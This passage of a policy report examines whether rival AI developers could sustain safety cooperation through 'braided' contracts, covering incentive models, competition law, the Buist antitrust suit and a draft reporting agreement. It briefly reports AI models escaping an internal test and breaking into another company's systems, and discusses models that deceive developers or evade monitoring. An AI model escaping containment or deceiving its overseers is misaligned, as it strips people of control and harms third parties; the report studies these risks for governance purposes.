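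METR has nonetheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This is some evidence of independence, though a mild disagreement about a threshold is a much easier test than a finding that would stop a release.

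### What the law adds

A developer could probably sue for a large loss if an evaluator published its secrets, but an evaluator that lost its access would have little to claim. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot. They could still have binding contracts, since a promise of access in return for a promise of confidentiality can be enough, but they would have no lost fees to recover.

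Reliance damages would also be small. Apollo's pilot uses 24 months of staff time. At a hypothetical cost of $25,000 a month, damages would be $600,000 even if OpenAI made the whole exercise useless, which would hardly deter a company of its size. Bad publicity or the loss of a respected evaluator would be a stronger deterrent.

A rival has no claim under the published terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI side by side, and each company gave it access to its most capable internal models. Each could learn something about the others from the report, but none had a known right to demand that METR look into a particular danger at a competitor. If Anthropic ended METR's access, OpenAI could do the same or complain publicly, but it couldn't ask a court to restore METR's access to Anthropic's models. It could do that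 only if the two developers had promised each other to keep an evaluator in place, with an agreed scope and a fixed notice period.

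## Which conditions for braiding hold between rival AI developers

Gilson and colleagues had a particular kind of deal in mind. Nobody can specify the product in advance, neither firm could develop it alone, and each design choice depends on repeated input from the other side. Their account of how such deals hold together adds further requirements. Two AI developers who wanted a braided contract on safety would need all of the following:

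- Neither side can specify the goal in advance.
- Each side knows useful things that the other doesn't.
- The partners become costly to replace as they work together.
- Each side can safely let the other see what it shares.
- A partner can notice cheating in time to respond, and can survive it.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) is an early statement on cooperation between AI companies, written when all three worked at OpenAI. It examines why companies that would all prefer careful development might still cut corners. A company that spends less on testing can release its model sooner. Its rivals then cut their own testing to keep up, and they all end up in about the same position as before, but with riskier systems.

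Askell and colleagues think a company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to do so, gains a lot when everyone cooperates and loses a lot when nobody does. It also helps if the company would lose little by cooperating alone and gain little by cheating while the others cooperate. They were writing about incentives in general, not contracts like Pharmacopeia's, but a braided contract would also have to limit what a company can gain by cheating and what its partner can lose. Between AI rivals, either could be very large.

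### A goal nobody can specify

AI safety meets this condition as well as drug research does. Two developers can't write down what a safe model would do in every situation. Askell and colleagues note that nobody can list all the inputs an AI system might receive, and that developers may misjudge how risky their own systems are. Developers also can't predict which dangerous behaviour next year's models will show, so a contract that listed today's tests would soon be out of date. A joint committee that revises the plan every quarter would suit them well.

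Some safety work is easy to specify, so an ordinary contract between two companies can cover it. For example, they can agree to fix a named security flaw by Friday or to run a published test on every new model.

A bigger difference from drug research is that the uncertainty never ends for AI developers. Once drug partners find a promising compound, their joint search is over, and ordinary contract remedies govern its trials and sale. No test can establish that a company's models are safe for good, because each new model raises the question again. Safety findings also don't usually earn royalties. Two developers would therefore stay in the collaborative phase, with only low-powered enforcement, for as long as they worked together. Deere and Stanadyne likewise foresaw no end to their collaboration.

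### What each developer knows

Pharmacopeia had the compound libraries, and Bristol-Myers Squibb had the targets and the money for trials. Frontier AI developers are much more alike. They hire from the same pool of researchers, read many of the same papers and can build their own safety tests, so given time, each could discover much of what the other might tell it.

Incidents are the clearest exception, because each developer mainly sees how its own models fail and how its own customers misuse them. Suppose a rare kind of failure happens on average once a year at each company. A developer that watches only its own models has a 22 per cent chance of seeing a case in any three months. If two developers pool their reports, the chance rises to 39 per cent. That could matter a great deal if the failure is an early sign of something worse.

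Developers can also learn from each other's test methods. People who build a model tend to test for the problems they expect, so a rival with different expectations may find something they missed. OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models in 2025 were useful for this reason. But a developer that has learned a rival's method can use it without the rival's help.

The work also involves less back-and-forth than joint design. A chemist often can't choose the next compound until the other firm has tested the last one, but a developer that reports a jailbreak to a rival and hears nothing back can still fix its own model and carry on. So each side has knowledge the other lacks, but neither needs the other's knowledge to make its own product.

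### Partners who can do without each other

If Apple had broken with its manufacturer SCI, it would have had fewer computers to sell. An AI developer that leaves a safety partnership can keep selling its models. It loses its partner's warnings and help with testing, and it may look bad, but its revenue doesn't depend on the warnings or the help.

Gilson and colleagues expected a technology race to keep partners working together, because replacing a partner takes time and delays do more harm in a race. Rival AI developers are racing against each other, so the race is more likely to discourage cooperation, since time spent on joint safety work can look like time lost.

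There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a lost partner might be impossible to replace. The switching cost is still limited to the value of the exchange, because a developer can give up the exchange instead of replacing the partner. If the exchange is worth 6 to a developer, in the invented millions of the earlier model, the developer loses at most 6 by giving it up. It would also lose 4 in other dealings, so its total loss is at most 10, just enough to deter cheating worth 10, however long the two have worked together.

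Cheating could easily be worth more than that, because a rival can put what it learns straight into a competing product. If the gain from cheating rises from 10 to 40 and everything else in the earlier model stays the same, cooperation sustains itself only if

40 ≤ 4 + 2*n*,

which first happens in round 18 instead of round 3. If a round lasts three months, that means waiting four and a half years. The legal sanction needed at the start rises from 6 to 36. The table shows when cooperation begins to sustain itself under other assumptions.

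| How the cost of replacing the partner grows | Gain from cheating is 10 | Gain is 40 | Gain is 40 and the partner notices half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2 a round | Round 3 | Round 18 | Round 38 |
| By 1 a round | Round 6 | Round 36 | Round 76 |
| By 0.5 a round | Round 12 | Round 72 | Round 152 |
| By 2 a round, but never above 6 | Round 3 | Never | Never |

These figures may understate the reputational losses from breaking a safety agreement. A developer that broke one might lose staff, customers and government contracts, and those losses could be much larger than 4. If they came to 30, cooperation would sustain itself from round 5 even with a gain of 40, provided that the partner always noticed. But outsiders would have to learn who cheated, which is hard in drug research. A concealed AI incident might be easier to trace to a developer, if it ever came out.

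Retaliation is also harder between safety partners. A developer can respond to a partner that stops sharing by doing the same, but withholding a warning about a dangerous flaw puts the partner's users at risk, and a bad accident at one company could bring heavy regulation on all developers. A conscientious developer would probably keep sending its most important warnings whatever its partner did. The partner can foresee this, so it has less to fear if it cheats.

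### What rivals can safely show each other

Jennejohn found that drug companies worry about valuable knowledge leaking to a partner, and AI developers have more reason to worry because their partner is also a competitor. Safety findings can reveal a lot about capabilities. For example, testers checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon have to get the best performance they can out of it, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own model.

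In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its results on many tasks. The instruction is useful to safety testers, and developers have since built it into some of their products. They also mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that score well. This method can make a model both safer and more capable.

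Anthropic's redactions to METR's October 2026 assessment suggest that developers take this risk seriously.

Bucknall and colleagues looked at four areas of safety research. For each, they asked whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | Main dangers for rivals who cooperate |
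|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security, and a partner could build in a hidden way to fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A participant may steer the rules in its own favour |
| Infrastructure | Shared software or computers for safety research | The same tools can speed up ordinary AI development |
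| Evaluations | Joint tests for dangerous abilities | Testing techniques may improve a rival's model, and some tests involve sensitive information |

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to work on together. This would help a braided contract, which needs a shared definition of an incident and a way to check reports. But the results of tests for dangerous abilities, which a partner would most want to see, are among the riskier things to share. The researchers think rivals could still cooperate on less sensitive tests, such as checking whether a model produces false or biased content, and on basic research into how reliable tests are.

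These conclusions rest on judgement rather than measurement, and mainly concern governments, with the United States and China as the example. Two American companies would have less reason to fear giving away military secrets to each other and more reason to fear losing customers. For example, a technique for getting better answers from a model may have no military use but still be very valuable to a competitor.

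Governments have sometimes shared information selectively with rivals. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

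Two developers could copy the treaty by agreeing exactly which records a visitor may see, and in how much detail. But a visitor limited to those records would learn much less about the other developer's people than Bristol-Myers's scientists could learn about Pharmacopeia's on their visits.

### Cheating that comes to light too late

Emisphere was slow to discover Eli Lilly's secret projects, but it survived, won in court and found a new partner. AI developers may have less time to notice cheating, and the consequences may be irreversible.

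One danger is a severe accident. A developer might learn that its model can evade the company's controls, hide this from its partner and release the model anyway. If many people are then hurt, the partner can end the relationship, but that won't undo the harm. The theory of braided contracts relies on each side noticing small betrayals and responding before large ones become possible, so it is much less useful if the first betrayal anyone notices is a disastrous one.

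The other danger is that one developer gains a decisive lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses the belief that whoever first controls artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every intellectual task, could dominate everyone else. If a developer could gain that much by cheating, it would no longer need a partner or a good reputation. In the model, it would lose nothing when the partner left, so no number of rounds would be enough to deter cheating. Askell and colleagues similarly warn that very fast progress could make safety cooperation resemble a game played only once, in which nobody can reward or punish anyone later.

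Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how supporters of racing see the choice, mostly with countries in mind. If neither side races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these values, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so even complete trust wouldn't make a self-interested developer hold back if it had to choose only once.

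They reject this picture because they think racing greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, even for the winner, and they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. To see how much this matters, suppose the danger reduces the value of racing alone to 2.5 and the value to each side of both racing to 1. Let *p* be the chance, in one developer's view, that its rival will hold back. Using the formula from Askell and colleagues, holding back is the better choice if

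3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) > 2.5*p* + 1(1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is above 67 per cent. If inspections gave enough warning for a developer to limit its losses when its rival raced, so that it got 0.5 instead of 0, then 50 per cent would do. A braided contract could therefore help by giving each side both early warning and more reason to trust the other. But it can help only if both developers already believe that racing alone is worse than holding back together.

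Askell and colleagues also consider the possibility that the race never ends and companies keep trying to stay ahead of each other. In that case, a developer that gained a few months by cheating might need its partner again the following year, as the theory assumes. But Askell and colleagues also expect developers that are close together in the race to have the most trouble cooperating, because each has a lot to gain from a small advantage.

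OpenAI offered a different answer to the problem of a decisive lead. Askell and colleagues quote its 2018 promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project with good values if that project came close to AGI first. The promise could reduce the pressure to race, but it relies on vague standards that courts find hard to apply. OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether a rival's values were good enough and whether the rival was close enough to AGI.

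### Why damages would deter so little

Reliance damages are a weak deterrent when the shared work is cheap and the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose one developer spends $200,000 preparing reports for its partner. The partner conceals an incident in which its model helped criminals break into a hospital's computers, and a second, similar attack costs other hospitals $500 million. The first developer can recover at most the $200,000 it spent. The hospitals normally would not have a claim under the contract because they aren't parties to it.

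Expectation damages wouldn't solve this, because they would be based on what the other developer would have gained from hearing about the incident, not on what the hospitals lost. In a drug partnership, by contrast, the firm that suffers most when a partner cheats can usually sue.

The hospitals might have a claim outside the contract, such as negligence. Askell and colleagues point out that even then, a very large harm may exceed what a company and its insurers can pay. Suppose a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the company could pay at most $50 billion. The expected harm to society is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million. A company that considered only its own losses would spend far too little on prevention.

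### Starting with little at stake

Askell and colleagues recommend that companies open up to each other gradually, so that none has much to gain by cheating at any one stage. In the earlier model, the amount a partner could steal started at 4 and grew by only 2 a round. Two developers could begin with a common format for incident reports and jailbreaks they have already fixed, then move on to tests of unreleased models.

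This is sensible but slow. With those numbers, neither side should show the other anything worth 40 before round 18, and the danger they most need to discuss may arrive sooner. Meeting every month would shorten the wait only if the partners learned as much about each other in a month as in a quarter. Rapid progress in AI makes this harder. If the value of what a partner could steal grew by 3 a round instead of 2, cheating would be the better choice from round 1.

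Starting slowly also reveals less about a partner's intentions when the partner could eventually gain an enormous amount by betraying the other firm. A firm that only hopes to force better royalty terms on its partner may not find it worthwhile to pretend to cooperate for years, but a firm that hopes to gain a decisive lead would.

### Sharing through a neutral evaluator

Two developers could instead give their sensitive information to an independent evaluator, which would tell each developer only what that developer needed to know about the other. A rival might learn that a model had failed a safety test without learning how the testers got it to fail. If this cut the gain from cheating from 40 to 8, cooperation would sustain itself from round 2. An evaluator with good access might also catch cheating that a competitor would miss.

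Bucknall and colleagues distinguish open-ended investigations from checks of specific claims, which would help limit what the evaluator discloses. Finding out what data a company used to train a model could produce answers very valuable to a rival, whereas checking the company's claim that it used a particular set of data needs only a yes or no. If the developers build the checking tools together, each might worry that the other has hidden a way to cheat in them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying people who find flaws.

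The developers would have to promise each other to keep the evaluator's access open. Each would also have less to lose by breaking with its rival than a partner in a braided contract does. Switching costs in such a contract grow because the partners learn about each other, but here each developer would mostly get to know the evaluator and would learn less about how its rival's staff think or handle a dispute. The arrangement would work more like an inspection system than a partnership, though it could still be the best one available.

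### Making cooperation worth more

Developers would have more reason to keep sharing if they lost something valuable when they stopped. Askell and colleagues suggest early access to the newest computing hardware as a possible reward for good conduct. Insurers could charge participants less, or large customers could refuse to buy from anyone else. If a developer would lose another 30 this way, cooperation would be self-sustaining from round 3 even when cheating was worth 40.

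The reward should depend on whether a developer files its reports and admits inspectors. If it depended on whether the developer's models pass their tests, the developer would have a reason to hide bad results. Someone must also be willing to withdraw the reward, and a chip maker might not want to cut off one of its largest customers.

The history of other industries gives some support to the argument that voluntary sharing works better with an outside sanction behind it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, inspects nuclear plants and helps their operators share good practice. People generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because the government's nuclear regulator can monitor the institute's programme and impose serious penalties. This is only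 one comparison, and the two industries are very different.

### Agreements among more than two developers

A larger group would learn more from its members' incidents. In the earlier example, six developers pooling their reports would have a 78 per cent chance of seeing the rare failure within three months, compared with 39 per cent for two. A group can also expel a cheat and carry on, which a pair cannot do. But unanimous decisions become harder. If each developer independently blocks one sound proposal in ten, two developers will approve 81 per cent of such proposals and six only 53 per cent. Leaks are also harder to trace, because any of five partners might be responsible. A member that read everyone else's reports while contributing almost nothing would be less noticeable in a group of six than in a pair. A large group might therefore do best to share incident reports widely and leave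 closer inspection to pairs of members or a neutral evaluator.

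## What competition law lets rival developers share

Most of the firms Gilson and colleagues studied did not compete with each other. Apple bought computers from SCI, and Pharmacopeia had compounds that Bristol-Myers Squibb needed. AI developers, by contrast, sell rival products to the same customers, and agreements between rivals face much stricter scrutiny under competition law (antitrust law in the US).

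A court will not enforce a promise that unlawfully restrains trade, so a process duty in a safety contract would not be binding if it broke competition law. A developer that fears a lawsuit may also decide not to share anything.

One unlawful promise need not make the whole contract unenforceable. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), the US Supreme Court made a buyer pay for onions even though the sale had been part of a scheme to prop up the price. The sale itself was lawful, and a court has to refuse enforcement only when its judgment would enforce the conduct that the law forbids. Two developers should therefore keep any legally risky promise separate from their duties to report and inspect.

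### Sharing results and agreeing to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it in two ways, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se, whatever the firms' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

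Courts normally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that even an exchange of prices can sometimes make a market more competitive. Courts consider what the firms exchange, how recent and specific it is, and how many competitors they have. Future prices and product plans are the riskiest to share, because rivals who know each other's plans can stop competing without agreeing to. Because there are so few frontier AI developers, a court would look closely at such an exchange between them.

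A report that a model helped someone break into a computer system reveals little about the developer's commercial plans. But if a developer must send test results to a rival 30 days before every release, the rival also learns the launch date. Felstead thinks that joint testing and incident reports are unlikely to raise serious concerns, but that access to unreleased models could reveal sensitive information of this kind.

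An agreement to slow development is much riskier, because a court could see it as a restriction on output. Felstead examines four versions of a plan from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), in which developers stop work on a type of model after a test finds a dangerous ability:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause. Nobody has agreed to anything, so the risk is small.
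- The developers sign a contract to pause when any of them finds the ability. A court could well hold this illegal per se.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and promises to pause if its own model or a rival's fails. This could still amount to a joint restriction on output, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason.
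- A law requires the pause. Developers that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to an agreement that restricts output if they have little experience with that kind of agreement, or if the product couldn't exist without it. College football, for example, couldn't exist without rules that the teams agree on. Developers could fairly argue that judges have little experience with AI safety pacts, but developers can plainly build models without one.

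An agreement to pause might be illegal even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act doesn't let firms defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Two developers who defended a pause by saying that racing makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument. Their defense would be stronger if they could show that the agreement improved their products or gave customers more reason to trust them.

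A braided contract does not avoid this problem. Two developers might put the reporting duties in the contract and rely on trust for the decision to pause, but the Sherman Act also covers informal understandings. If they privately understood that each would pause when the other reported a failure, the lack of a written promise would not protect them.

In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project nearing AGI and start assisting it. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the other developer would presumably have to agree to accept its help. Once the two had settled the terms, a court might treat their arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

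### The case against four developers

On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent subscribers across the country and accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their models.

The plaintiffs base their case almost entirely on public statements. According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, they treat Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September as the proposal. Elon Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. The plaintiffs add that company representatives had been meeting regularly since July.

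In Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company that decides on its own to slow down.

The plaintiffs' theory of harm is unusual because no price has gone up. They argue that subscribers pay partly for ongoing improvements, so if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly, customers get less for the same money. Levine notes that the plaintiffs concede the effect hasn't yet shown up in products.

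The damages could still be large, because a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can normally recover three times the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 million people pay $20 a month and a jury decides that a slowdown made a year's subscriptions worth 5 per cent less. Subscribers have lost $12 each, or $240 million in total, and the companies would owe triple that, $720 million. A developer that wrongly hid an incident from its partner might owe $200,000 in reliance damages. A cautious legal department comparing the two figures would advise saying as little as possible, even though a lawsuit over incident reports is much less likely to succeed than one over a slowdown.

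The plaintiffs still have a lot to prove. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar conduct by rivals is not enough on its own to show an agreement. Executives who publicly endorse a rival's essay have done more than act alike, but an endorsement does not by itself commit them to carrying out the essay's plan.

By 3 October all four companies had received the complaint and none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. The court set the first case conference for 23 December and had not yet decided whether the four plaintiffs could represent other subscribers.

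The case could discourage developers from asking whether a plan is legal. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver, or official permission under antitrust law, and Altman had replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite Amodei's statement as proof that the companies understood they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. But the plaintiffs also say they do not object to companies asking for an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

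### Existing protection in America and Europe

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects many joint research projects. It covers experiments, the testing of models and prototypes, and the "collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information". Courts must judge such projects under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), they can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. If the act applied in the invented example, this would reduce damages from $720 million to $240 million.

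The act probably wouldn't protect a slowdown, such as an agreement to delay a release. It excludes agreements that restrict how a partner markets or provides its products, agreements that divide a market, and exchanges of prices or sales figures that the project doesn't reasonably need. Two developers could probably still design a test for deception together and compare the results under its protection.

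Felstead also notes that the protection applies to people "making or performing a contract", which is a good reason to put the reporting duties in writing. A developer that shares results under a signed research agreement has a stronger claim to protection than one whose scientists share findings informally. The act also protects bodies that develop standards, but not the companies that take part in them, so the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might have protection that its members lack.

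A second law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, fully exempts a much narrower activity from antitrust law. Companies may exchange signs of a cyber threat or ways to defend against one. Two developers could use the exemption to warn each other about hackers trying to steal their models. It is much harder to apply to a finding that a model can help design a pathogen or that it deceives the people overseeing it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) finds some merit in the argument that the law already covers relevant safety research, but argues that Congress should remove the doubt. The law expired in September 2025 and Congress revived it only temporarily, so developers would need to check that it was in force.

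There is less official guidance than there used to be. In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaborations between competitors. These included "safety zones" for firms with a combined market share of 20 per cent or less, and for research where at least three independent efforts could compete with the joint one. An agreement among most of the frontier AI developers would have fallen outside both zones, but the guidelines also explained how the agencies would analyse such agreements.

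The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy and didn't reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In March 2026 Felstead was still urging the agencies to reinstate and update them.

Developers can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The department may answer that it has no present intention to sue or that it will sue, or it may decline to say. Felstead suspects that the prospect of the third answer has discouraged developers from asking, because it would leave them more worried than before. Even a favourable answer doesn't bind the department later or stop a private lawsuit like *Buist*. Still, a braided contract would suit this procedure fairly well, since the department could read exactly what the developers must share.

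European Union law has a similar rule. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition and makes them automatically void. The ban extends to looser coordination, such as exchanging plans so that each rival can predict what the other will do. An agreement can be exempt if the restriction is necessary to produce real benefits, consumers get a fair share of them and enough competition remains. A 2023 regulation exempts many joint research agreements without a case-by-case assessment, but competitors qualify only with a combined market share of 25 per cent or less, and they generally can't agree to limit output. The regulation treats cooperation as most useful when partners bring "complementary skills, assets or activities", which fits a drug company and a small laboratory better than two AI developers with similar skills.

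### Whether developers need an exemption

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much developers can cooperate on safety under present law. Anthropic's Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver and didn't think officials had to take part in the developers' conversations. Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, thought no waiver was needed and cited airlines as an industry where companies help each other on safety, Claims Journal reports.

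The two positions may conflict less than they appear to, because they seem to concern different activities. Lehane is probably right about exchanging incident reports and test methods. Amodei had also proposed limits on the pace of progress, and a company that agreed on such limits with its rivals would be taking a serious legal risk without a waiver or a new law.

Felstead proposes several reforms. Congress could extend the research act to cover pauses, if a specific danger triggered them and the process was transparent, time-limited and open to review. It could also create an exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models, as it did for cybersecurity information. The Law Reform Institute had drafted a bill of this kind by May 2025. Under the bill, the government could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The agencies could act sooner by issuing new guidelines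 with a safe harbour for safety research, or a joint policy statement like the one they published on cybersecurity in 2014.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Claims Journal reported in September that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, but that no AI proposal was likely to pass before the end of the year.

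One objection to an exemption is that developers may not need it. Felstead himself thinks courts would probably uphold most safety collaborations, and he worries mainly about the uncertainty. An exemption for a short list of topics could even increase that uncertainty, if companies inferred that anything missing from the list was illegal.

Another objection is that developers could abuse it. A leading company might welcome a "safety" pause that stopped a smaller rival from catching up, and its motive could be hard to distinguish from real caution. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in *Buist*, goes further, warning against leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between profit-making companies. His complaint applies less to an exchange of incident reports, because each company still decides for itself what to do.

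New official guidance without an exemption seems a sensible compromise for information sharing, because the law is already fairly favourable and developers mainly need reassurance. Guidance would help much less with a joint pause, since it can't stop customers from suing.

### Safer and riskier duties

A braided contract could include most of the useful process duties with little legal risk, as long as those duties don't involve prices, launch dates or decisions about what to sell. The ratings below are rough judgements about American law.

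| Duty | Legal risk | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Report attacks on models | Low | Share only what helps the other developer defend itself |
| Report incidents and repaired jailbreaks | Low | Leave out customer names and sales figures |
| Compare tests of released models | Low | Sign a research agreement and notify the agencies |
| Admit an independent evaluator | Low | Have the evaluator keep launch dates and training methods secret |
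| Share results from unreleased models | Moderate | Send them only to the evaluator, or to safety staff with no role in product decisions |
| Decide jointly which tests to run | Low to moderate | Give the committee no say over releases |
| Get a rival's approval before a release | High | Let each developer decide alone |
| Pause when a rival's model fails a test | High | Require a warning instead |

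In the Pharmacopeia contract, one sceptical scientist on the joint committee could hold up the choice of which compounds to pursue. Between AI rivals, a similar veto over the next joint test would probably be acceptable, but a veto over the next product would let one competitor keep another's model off the market. Senior managers who meet to settle a disagreement about testing should avoid discussing launch plans for the same reason.

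Penalties for outsiders are also risky. If the developers persuaded a chip maker or large customers to cut off a rival that refused to join, the rival could accuse them of a group boycott, which courts sometimes treat as illegal per se. It would be safer for each insurer or customer to decide independently to favour developers that accept inspections.

A shared limit on capability, such as the perplexity threshold that OpenAI's leaders have suggested, would be the promise most open to challenge under competition law, because competitors would be agreeing on how good their products may become. Without a new law or a government order, a developer that broke the promise could argue that it had never been enforceable.

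## A draft safety agreement between two developers, tested on three disputes

Felstead lists incidents and near misses among the things AI developers could usefully report to each other, but leaves the structure of a formal agreement to later work. The six-clause draft below is this report's own illustration of what one might look like. No developer has signed or proposed it, and its numbers are invented except where they come from a law or a code. The parties are two imaginary rivals, Alder and Birch.

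### Borrowing a definition of an incident

Alder and Birch need a definition of an incident that an arbitrator could apply. California already has one in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It requires developers of frontier models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), alters them or takes them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
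- A catastrophic risk does actual harm. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

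Only the last of these can apply before anyone has suffered harm. That mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the computer systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. California said the break-in fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

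The European Union has a wider definition. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission) covers serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is hurt. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the act, though future incidents may not be.

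| | SB 53 | EU code | The draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic damage | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU list, plus near misses |
| First report | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 days for critical infrastructure, otherwise 5 |
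| Later reports | Optional | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | As in the EU code |
| Who receives them | A state office, or another authority in an emergency | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | The other developer's safety staff and a neutral evaluator |

Alder couldn't rely on the official reports to learn about Birch's incidents. California exempts those reports from its public records law, and the California Office of Emergency Services' first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, isn't due until 1 January 2027.

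The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". That definition is too loose for a contract, since almost any jailbreak could have led to a serious incident. The draft counts an event as a near miss only if a model got past at least one safeguard meant to stop it, a condition an arbitrator could check.

### The six clauses

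1. Reports. Each developer reports every serious incident and near miss involving its models, released or not, by the deadlines in the table. Within ten days it also reports the result of every run of the dangerous-capability tests on an agreed list. It must report any attempt by a model to deceive its testers or evade monitoring, whatever the model's score. Each month a named senior manager signs a statement that the reports are complete, even if there was nothing to report.
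2. Inspection. A neutral evaluator may examine test logs, transcripts and incident records, choose which ones to examine, and interview staff without a manager present. It tells the other developer whether the reports are complete and describes any missing safety finding, but keeps training methods and launch dates secret.
3. Joint review. Three safety researchers from each developer meet every month. They decide unanimously which tests belong on the list and whether to repeat one. They keep minutes and have no say over releases.
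4. Escalation. If the committee can't agree within seven days, the two chief executives must discuss the question within another five. If they haven't settled it three days later, the evaluator repeats or extends the disputed test and gives both developers the result. A claim that a developer broke the agreement goes to an arbitrator, who can order it to hand over a report or admit the evaluator, and can award the other developer its provable costs. A developer that knowingly hides a reportable finding, or knowingly misuses one it received, owes $25 million.
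5. Use. A developer may use what it receives only to find, prevent or repair dangerous behaviour in its own models. Only named safety staff may see the material, and they may not work on products for six months afterwards. These limits last for five years after the agreement ends. Nobody is barred from reporting a danger to a public authority.
6. Exit. Either developer may leave on six months' notice without giving a reason. Its duties to report and admit the evaluator continue until the notice runs out.

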